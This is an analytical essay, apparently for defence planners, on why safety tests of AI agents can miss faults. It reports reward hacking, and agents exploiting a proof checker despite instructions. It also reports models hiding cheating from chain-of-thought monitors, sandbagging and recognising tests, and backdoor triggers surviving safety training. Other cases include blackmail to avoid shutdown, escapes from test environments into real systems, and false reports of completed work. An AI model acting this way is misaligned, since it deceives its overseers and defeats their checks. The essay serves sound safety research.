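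AI is already useful for monitoring other AI. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a second model read these chains of thought and effectively flagged cheating on programming tasks. The models often stated their plans openly, sometimes writing "Let's hack". In June 2026, according to MIRI, the programming company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a software engineering test, a job that would have taken people a long time. According to the Singapore Consensus, frontier developers now use AI for much of their internal oversight, including safety evaluations.

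AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check. A simple program can test whether a jailbreak works, so a model can propose thousands and the program can keep the ones that succeed. Many bugs can be checked the same way. An argument that a model has no hidden objective is much harder to check, because a wrong argument can look just like a right one. This fits METR's finding that models were poor at designing new evaluations. AI may therefore become very good at finding faults in agents well before it can provide much confidence that none are left.

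Checking a model's work gets harder as the model improves. OpenAI points out that it is impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. Reviewers would have the same problem with a long piece of alignment research by a model that understood the subject better than they did. If the model was misaligned, it could deliberately leave a flaw that reviewers might miss or take for an honest mistake.

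A second AI could do the checking, but then someone has to check that the second AI is reliable. Reading an AI's chain of thought helps only if it reflects the AI's actual reasoning. When OpenAI penalised a model for thinking about cheating, it still cheated in most cases and learned to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore advises developers not to put strong pressure on chains of thought in training, so that they remain useful for monitoring.

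Researchers can test safety checks by planting faults for them to find. The UK AI Security Institute did this with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Researchers told models to sandbag, then tried to catch them with a monitor that read the model's outputs and reasoning, and with a probe, a small program trained to recognise signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity. In small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitors did worse on harder tasks. Both were less accurate with a larger model on a more complex task that involved using tools. Monitors had particular trouble telling deliberate failures from unintended ones.

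Planted faults are a sound way to measure a checker, and a defence ministry could use them too. They show how well the checker catches the faults that researchers thought of planting. Models trained to imitate weaker ones were harder to catch than models told to sandbag, and a fault that arose by accident in training might be harder still.

AI will probably speed up safety research, perhaps by a lot, but the gains will be smaller for the parts that depend on human judgement. Those parts take time even if AI does most of the other work, as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also argues.

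### What researchers say is still unsolved

The 2026 Singapore Consensus says in its note for policymakers that capabilities, use and revenues are rising faster than the ability to measure and manage the risks. This is a useful check on the optimism above, because the contributors include people from frontier developers and government safety institutes as well as academics. The document came out of a May 2026 meeting that Singapore organised to help safety research keep pace with capabilities.

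Several of the problems it lists would affect the summarising agent directly:

- Evaluations need to work even when a model knows it is being tested and may understate its abilities or conceal misalignment.
- Tests of reliability need to predict better how an agent will perform in real use.
- Agents need stronger defences against hidden instructions in what they read.
- Developers who use AI to supervise other AI need ways to verify that the supervision works.

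The contributors describe behaviours that undermine control, such as evaluation awareness, as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. They also see these behaviours as early warnings that people could lose control of future systems.

Some protections are much more mature than others. The companion report on agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, keeping records that others can audit, and making sure people can interrupt it. Organisations can apply some of these with existing tools, but methods for managing many interacting agents, or agents assembled from several suppliers' components, are still at the research stage. This matters for a system like the Department of Defense's Agent Network, where the danger may come from how the agents work together rather than from any one of them.

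Researchers have reasons to stress what still needs funding, so a list of research priorities is not a neutral measure of how bad things are. The contributors are also more hopeful about some areas than others. For example, they consider the science on child sexual abuse material comparatively mature and say that the main obstacle is getting developers to adopt common standards. But the list does not support the conclusion that assurance for a highly autonomous agent is nearly ready.

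### Slowing the frontier

Developers could slow down if safety research needs more time. This idea became mainstream in the industry in 2026. In July, staff from competing companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for government help building the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

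In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for two reasons that the slowdown was already necessary. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in the Hugging Face incident, agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could turn much of the internet's infrastructure into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

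Amodei did not support the calls for a pause in 2023 because he could not see what researchers would have done with the time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his four priorities for that time: better day-to-day operations (such as monitoring and secure test environments), alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside models), and testing.

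The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that others could verify what the companies were doing. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer might have to show that it had particular safety properties before taking it further.

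Amodei's second essay, in November, proposes laws to back this up. They would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

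Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, rather than 60 to 90. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors, though Amodei says the company may lengthen it. On METR's trend since 2023, time horizons grow by about 8% in 14 days and by 37% to 61% in 60 to 90 days, so the longer wait would give evaluators considerably more to work with. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says this helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. So a company can slow down by itself, at least for a few weeks, and do useful work in that time.

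Companies considering longer delays face a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that they all slow down, but each one gains by continuing regardless of what the others do, so they all continue. Embedded evaluators would help by showing whether rivals were keeping their promises, but companies would still gain by breaking theirs, which is why Amodei also wants laws.

Some critics don't think AI companies should have this role. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for market share is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the company proposing the rules is winning the race. OpenAI argued in June that no single company should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones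 choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete.

The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) objects that rules would protect large companies, which can afford to comply more easily than new competitors. It also notes that in 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company held back the full GPT-2 model over fears that now look exaggerated. The worry about competition is a good reason to design the rules carefully. The GPT-2 example is less convincing, because Amodei now bases his case largely on an actual attack.

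Others think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts they would have much force. A company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements and revealed little, and evaluators have so far received less access than "employee-like" suggests. He also complains that Amodei says AI can be built safely but doesn't explain why he believes it. This last objection is serious because a slowdown helps only if researchers can solve the problem in the time it gives them.

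A slowdown would not automatically produce more safety research either, because companies could spend the time selling their existing models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore suggests that the government could require companies to use a set share of their computing power for safety research and another share for serving customers. Requiring 100% for customers would amount to a pause, since no computing power would be left for developing new models.

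Politics may be the largest obstacle. Amodei himself had earlier called even a substantial slowdown untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on. The commentator Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back. But Amodei's second essay notes that the White House has since endorsed steps similar to embedded evaluators and set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

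The American public is more favourable to AI safety rules than the president is. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep such rules even if they slow development. After the November elections, the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for a pacing law, an override would need up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports, to have a better chance.

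It is therefore possible to choose how fast frontier AI advances, but a defence ministry can't count on others to do so. Even without an agreement between AI companies or a treaty with China, it can delay connecting AI agents to its own networks, but the delay helps only if the ministry uses the time to test each agent for the network it would join.

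## Why tests can miss faults a model has learned

A ministry that tests an agent before connecting it wants to know how the agent will behave afterwards. The test only shows how the agent behaved in the situations the testers chose, scored by the measure they used. If the measure is faulty, an agent can score well by exploiting the fault, which is called reward hacking. Even if the measure is sound, an agent that has learned the wrong objective can score well if that objective leads to the same behaviour as the right one in every situation tested. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

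### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a way to do this without writing the reward by hand. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that was closer to the goal. A program learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these judgements.

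A robot being trained to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved, and training reinforced the behavior. The process worked as designed, but it rewarded the appearance of a grasp from one camera angle. The robot would have passed a final test that used the same camera and evaluators. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, but they could do so only because they had noticed it.

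CNAS notes that a growing share of frontier progress since late 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks such as maths problems and programming. Each task needs an automatic check, and training will reinforce any behaviour that passes it, including behaviour the designers did not anticipate.

It is difficult to keep so many checks reliable. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none, according to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón*. It had also learned to pile up caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training tasks. In April it stopped changing its training environments (the tasks and their checks) for about a month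 and reviewed them. More than 10% of the environments had some fault, and human reviewers had dismissed some real warnings as false alarms.

Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) reports on a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 71 mathematical problems to solve. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned that they would detect any attempt. The agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and the news spread through a shared library. Over the next 27 minutes, the program suddenly began marking the remaining problems as solved, which would have looked like a breakthrough to anyone watching only the score.

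The researchers read the logs and found that 9 agents had exploited the flaw deliberately and 5 after some initial reluctance. Another 24 refused, and some of those reported the others. The remaining 62 never noticed the flaw. So 14% of all the agents cheated, but 37% of the 38 that noticed the flaw did. An agent that never finds a loophole gets the same clean record as one that finds it and leaves it alone, but only the second agent's record is good evidence of what it will do when it finds another.

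Measurements of reward hacking are unreliable because the people or AI models looking for it can miss it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into programming tasks so that a program can automatically detect when a model has used one. This makes the count much more trustworthy for those loopholes, but it doesn't include the use of loopholes that nobody knows about.

### Goal misgeneralisation

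*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the terms researchers use as synonyms or near-synonyms for reward hacking. The difference still matters to testers, because better scoring would have exposed the robot arm but would not reveal a fault that appears only in situations the test leaves out.

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), in which researchers deliberately produced the fault in an agent playing a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It gets 10 points for the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the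 enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

The reward was correct throughout, but in the training levels "go right" and "get the coin" earned exactly the same points. The agent learned to go right, apparently because that was easier to learn. More tests with the coin at the right-hand end would not have revealed the fault.

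Langosco and colleagues define the fault like this. Developers train an agent on a reward R, and then something about its surroundings changes. The agent now earns little of R, but still acts capably, as if it were maximising a different reward R′. To tell this apart from mere floundering, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes:

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side is the probability that the agent takes that path if it is pursuing a goal, averaged over the goals it might have. The right side is the probability that it takes the path if it is following an arbitrary program with no goal. If R is low and the left side is larger on average, the agent is competently doing the wrong thing.

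This can happen only if training is varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, and some other objective correlates with the intended one during training but diverges from it later. Both conditions are common in real work. Suppose that in all the material used to train the summarising agent, the most important item each night came from the most highly classified source. An agent that learned to put the most highly classified item first would have scored as well as one that learned to put the most important item first. It could work for a year without a complaint, then put the wrong item first on a night when the most important one was an unclassified weather report.

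More varied training helps if it varies the right thing. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But CoinRun's program-generated layouts already varied widely, and that variety had not prevented the fault.

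A little variety in training was also not enough in another of the games, where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. An agent that had always found the cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area in training. The researchers knew which feature to vary because they had created the misleading pattern themselves. Someone testing the summarising agent would first have to suspect that it was using classification in place of importance.

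### Why more capability can make the fault worse

Greater capability fixes incompetence, but better jumping would only make the CoinRun agent run past the coin more reliably. Langosco and colleagues point out that an incompetent agent poses only a risk of accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

A simple model makes this more precise. Let c be the probability that a system achieves whatever it is pursuing. In a share p of cases, its objective differs from the one its operators intend. Achieving its objective is worth g when the two agree and costs h when they don't. The average value of a task is then

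c × [(1 − p)g − ph]

If a system has the right objective, p is zero and the value is cg, which rises with capability. If the objective is wrong, the expression in square brackets becomes negative once p exceeds g/(g + h). When a wrong order does 100 times as much harm as a right one does good, the objectives need to differ in only about 1% of cases to reach that threshold. Above it, every increase in c makes the system more harmful.

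A test with no cases where the objectives differ would still give a score of cg. The planning staff could therefore upgrade the agent every six months and see a better test result each time, even though each upgrade left them worse off.

CNAS adds that a misaligned system's errors are more likely to compound than an unreliable one's. An unreliable logistics program occasionally wastes supplies and may correct itself, while one with the wrong objective errs in the same direction every day and may work against attempts to correct it.

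Holding p fixed may be too pessimistic. The CoinRun agent couldn't infer what its designers wanted, but a frontier model can often infer what people mean, and a more capable one may do so more often. Developers also learn from their mistakes. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were prone to reward hacking, and later models from both companies were more capable and misbehaved less. So greater capability doesn't have to make the problem worse, but staff can't tell from a rising test score whether it has.

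### How cheating can spread

According to CNAS, Anthropic found in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack, or cheat, on programming tasks became more inclined towards sabotage, deception and cooperation with malicious users in other settings.

Anthropic then gave these models ordinary safety training. Afterwards, the models seemed aligned on prompts that resembled the training, but remained misaligned on other tasks. This looks much like the coin example, since the training rewarded good behaviour in one sort of situation and the models learned to behave well there. A tester whose questions resembled the safety training would have passed them. In separate work, Anthropic trained models to misbehave only when they met a particular trigger. Those models also passed standard safety evaluations, and the triggers still worked after safety training that included deliberate attempts to provoke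 the bad behaviour.

One counterintuitive remedy is to tell models during training that reward hacking is acceptable. When developers did this, the models still reward hacked, but the broader misbehaviour did not follow. This is probably because a model that has permission to cheat does not also learn to break rules, as it would if it were cheating against instructions. Developers can then tell the finished model not to reward hack.

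A later experiment suggests the spread has limits. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had trained a model on 80 of its own environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the model tried to escape from its test environment, attack infrastructure and alter its own reward, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. Neither Anthropic's released models nor the same model before this training did anything comparable.

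Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a model, nicknamed Hacker Opus by Anthropic, that was no worse than the regular version on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to go rogue when urged to. It misbehaved only when the prompt announced that it would be graded and the grader was plainly visible. The blog contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which a model trained to write insecure code became immoral about almost everything and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

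Testers may find the narrower kind of spread harder to detect. A model that praises Hitler reveals its fault in the first conversation, whereas Hacker Opus would have passed any alignment test that did not look like a graded task. Ordinary work can also come to look like a graded task. If the planning staff scored its agent's draft orders every night and showed the agent the results, the staff might be recreating the conditions in which a model like Hacker Opus misbehaves.

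This is a reason to ask how developers trained a model as well as how it performed on tests. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common. If the method works on frontier models, developers could remove the cause of a fault instead of training away the symptoms that tests happen to reveal. The paper came out only in December 2026, so no ministry could yet base a decision on it.

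### Models that recognise tests

Unlike the robot arm and the CoinRun agent, frontier models often detect when they are being tested. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote during a task that someone might have inserted an odd sentence "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

Remarks by models that they might be in a test have become far more common. In some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated this over 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4, according to CNAS. Both models came out in 2025. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that it associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. So at least some of its good behaviour in the tests depended on recognising that it was being tested.

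In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it otherwise misbehaves at a rate m and recognises a share r of tests, testers will measure a rate of (1 − r)m. When r is 10%, they will measure nine tenths of the true rate, which is a small error, but when r is 80%, they will measure only a fifth of it. A model that misbehaved in 5% of real cases would then appear to do so in 1%.

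Testers can discard the runs in which a model mentions being tested, but this doesn't remove the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, therefore treat spoken awareness as a lower bound. They measured recognition directly by showing models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking questions about which kind each one was. They scored the answers so that 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect separation. (A score of 0.89 means that, given one random transcript of each kind, the model rates the test as more test-like 89% of the time.)

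The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score overall. Li and colleagues found that every model rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use, so some of the score reflects writing style. They corrected for this as far as they could. A model that can spot a test when asked also won't necessarily consider whether it is being tested when no one asks, or behave any differently if it does.

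The trend continues in the system cards of late 2026, the reports on tests and safeguards that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's card states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which was already highly aware, as thezvi notes in a review of the card. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is also much more aware than its predecessors. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi finds evidence in both directions on whether this affected its results much, and considers the size of the effect unclear.

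It can also be hard to tell which way a test is wrong. A model may behave well because it infers that someone is watching, or badly because it infers that it is in a simulation where nothing has consequences. On tests of ability, it may hold back or exploit being tested. This makes results such as GPT-6.2 Astra's in biology hard to interpret. Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's high-level tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that Astra detected the tests and underperformed. He may be right, but the tests could also measure different skills, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

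Evaluation awareness is part of a wider trend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that oversight of AI agents relies on are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Google's training accident

A model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, can reveal a fault that its results conceal. In October 2026 Google described how easily training can spoil this source of evidence. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been able to act on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon:

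| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related wording in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks the model did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that the problem had more than halved, when it had grown. If hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, silent hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

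In a comparable Google run where the reasoning no longer affected the penalty, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so penalising the reasoning probably caused the silence in the other run. Neither run was part of a model that Google released, and a small run may not predict exactly what happens in a large one. But the result agrees with OpenAI's earlier finding that a model penalised for thinking about cheating learned to hide its intent. Google now avoids training models directly against its monitors, according to thezvi.

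Buyers can create the same pressure as a misplaced penalty. CNAS warns that if governments reject models because their reasoning contains signs of misalignment, developers will have an incentive to train models not to show those signs. A planning staff that wanted honest evidence would have to treat a model's stated bad intention as useful information, and respond in some way other than choosing the vendor whose model never states one.

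### Are the tests too contrived?

Much of the most alarming evidence comes from invented scenarios. In June 2025 Anthropic placed models in a simulated company where they could read and send email. In one scenario, the model learned that the company was about to shut it down and that an executive was having an affair. Leading models regularly resorted to blackmail.

Critics object that nothing like this happens in practice. The scenario combines a threat, a secret and an opportunity, and a model trained on many stories may simply continue this one in the obvious way. Anthropic's researchers conceded that such a combination of cues was implausible in real use. CNAS considers the criticism reasonable, and notes that up to early 2026 the misbehaviour seen in experiments had been more severe than anything seen in deployed models.

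Google DeepMind's own tests partly support the critics. In *Gram* (2026), its researchers put Gemini models through 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, and many of these cases came from overeagerness, including excessive role-playing. The rate rose to as much as 8% when the AI running the test played a more adversarial part, according to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*. A reader commenting on that article notes that sabotage fell when the researchers removed phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the scenario, and asks how much of the result reflects those phrases and how much misalignment. If a few words can change the rate, it is not a good estimate of how often the models would commit sabotage in real use.

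CNAS replies that misbehaviour in a contrived scenario is still a failure, and that it limits what developers can promise about less contrived ones. This is partly right. One case of blackmail, however strange the circumstances, disproves the claim that a model would never do it, but doesn't show how often to expect it. The critics' point also applies to good results. If artificial scenarios are a poor guide to real behaviour, passing them is weak evidence of safety, especially because implausible scenarios are probably easier for a model to recognise as tests.

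More realistic evidence tends to show milder faults. In conversations representative of its real use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes made up facts and citations, or said it had done things it had not, even though its own reasoning indicated that these claims were untrue. Anthropic has since built scenarios closer to the way AI companies use agents, in which a model can edit code, run experiments and write to researchers. Some models secretly changed the work they were doing, and several others interfered without permission but disclosed it.

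Tests were also less separate from real systems than either side had assumed. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had got into outside organisations' systems during testing, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google did not regard its own cases as misalignment, because Gemini stopped each time after identifying the service as real. That is a fair distinction, but Gemini had already gained access by the time it stopped.

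In the tests behind Anthropic's incidents, the instructions wrongly told the model that it had no internet access, and in some cases a real website had the same name as the fictional target. ITmedia reports that Anthropic blamed the set-up in part, but also saw signs that the model had explained away evidence against its first assumption. A model that is used to tests can therefore mistake a real system for a simulated one, which is the opposite of the mistake that worries testers. This would be easy to do on a command network, because armed forces design their exercises to look as much like real operations as possible.

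## What changes when a model is used in defence and intelligence

Most of the evidence about faults in frontier models comes from programming and other civilian work, so military planners have to judge how far it applies to a command network. CNAS argues that military use makes several of these problems harder, and that trust is replacing capability as the main limit on what armed forces can do with AI.

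### Trust as the limit

Until recently, frontier models weren't good enough to analyse complex intelligence or plan whole operations, so agencies lost little by limiting their access to data and giving them no authority. As models improve, staff lose more each day they keep a capable agent off the command network. CNAS expects the advantage to go to whichever country can field systems it can rely on.

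This is a good account of what would make AI most useful, but a weaker prediction of what armed forces will do. A lack of trust limits deployment only if someone refuses to deploy systems they don't trust. The Department of Defense's AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A department that takes this view may connect a system before finding out whether it is trustworthy.

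### Why civilian results may not carry over

War puts AI agents in situations that nobody has tested them in. A programming agent handles millions of fairly ordinary tasks, and its users often notice failures the same day. An agent on a command network might work through years of exercises before its first war, when the enemy, the pace and the kind of reports it reads would all change at once. An agent that has learned the wrong objective can behave well until conditions change (goal misgeneralisation), so the fault is likely to appear during a war.

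An enemy will also look for failures. If the summarising agent goes badly wrong on one document in a million and reads 1,000 a night, the staff should expect a failure about once every three years. But an enemy who discovered what sort of document caused the failure could plant one every night. Civilian systems have attackers too, and the results on jailbreaks and prompt injection come from people trying to cause failures. But criminals have good reason to use a weakness as soon as it pays, whereas a state may save one for a crisis.

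Defence and intelligence work requires secrecy, deception and force, whereas developers have mostly trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless. An intelligence agency needs a model that withholds information from users without the right clearance, helps to mislead an enemy, and assists with lawful attacks, but does none of this without authorisation. Testers therefore can't count every lie as a failure, as they can with a civilian model, and have to establish who authorised the lie and whom it was meant to deceive.

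Civilian models already face a version of this problem, since they have to keep one customer's data from another. Developers have also begun to write specifications that set out whose instructions take priority. The experiments on reward hacking give some reason for hope, because models that had permission to cheat in training did not misbehave more broadly. Clearly authorising deception in military work might likewise keep it from spreading to other behaviour, but that is a guess. CNAS notes that researchers have done little work on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave.

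It also suggests that stories about military AI turning on its operators, which are common in training data, could make such behaviour more likely. There is some evidence that fiction about misaligned AI affects models, but the claim about military stories is speculative. Together these arguments show that a civilian test score could be misleading on a command network, but not by how much.

### The Patriot failures

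The Patriot air defence system shows how unfamiliar conditions can expose a fault, even in conventional software that engineers can inspect. A Patriot radar tracks an incoming missile by predicting where it will be next and looking only in that part of the sky. In 1991 the prediction depended on a clock that counted tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the computer lost about 0.000000095 seconds at every tick. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks:

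3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched the wrong place, found nothing and did not engage the missile that killed the 28 soldiers.

The US General Accounting Office, which investigated for Congress, found that Patriot's designers had expected the system to defend against aircraft in Europe, move often and run for only a few hours at a time. Two weeks before the attack, Israel had reported that the system lost accuracy after running for eight hours. The Army wrote a software correction and warned users about very long running times, but did not tell them how long was too long. Restarting the computer regularly would have avoided the error. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

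In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because of how their crews and the automated system worked together. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both of its crew. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system's criteria covered such missiles worldwide rather than just those Iraq might have had, which made a false match more likely. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery's crew could not see the wider airspace because they lacked their full communications equipment. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had stressed quick reactions. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic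 missile, killing the pilot.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, later found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack. But in the main phase of the war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, so even a very low false alarm rate was dangerous. The task force recommended better identification equipment, better links to the rest of the air defence network, and more operator control over the system's major actions.

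Engineers cannot correct a neural network the way they corrected the Patriot's clock. The remedies for the Patriot's failures in 2003 would carry over better, because a planning staff can also give its people more information and more time before they act on an agent's recommendations.

### Simulated crises

Researchers can't observe a model advising a government in a nuclear crisis, so they use simulations. A 2024 study by Rivera and others started much of this work. It had five models play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, and ran each simulation ten times. According to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but later studies have found some of the same tendencies.

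In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models played 21 games and 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

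GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. A tester who had tried only open-ended games would have thought the model cautious. The deadlines appeared only in particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

Models launched all-out nuclear war three times, but only one launch, by Gemini, was deliberate. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and a rule that simulated accidents changed it to the most extreme one. The prompts also encouraged boldness. Some described an opportunity that might not come again, and one of the two leaders had a reputation for taking risks.

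The 95% figure is also a percentage of whole games, each with about 31 separate choices by the two sides, so it does not mean that models recommend nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Even if each choice had only a 2% chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, nearly half of such games would include it (1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%).

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), looked at single choices. It varied the country and wording in 151 nuclear policy scenarios to make 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt five times to eight models, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They chose to use them in under 2%.

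The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. In those cases, whether a commander saw a nuclear option would depend on which run the staff used. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also the most likely to choose nuclear use.

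The country a model was advising affected its answers more than the wording did. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some countries do threaten early nuclear use. In an earlier study by Jensen and others, which covered several kinds of crisis, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. Staff therefore can't assume a pattern from one test will appear in the next.

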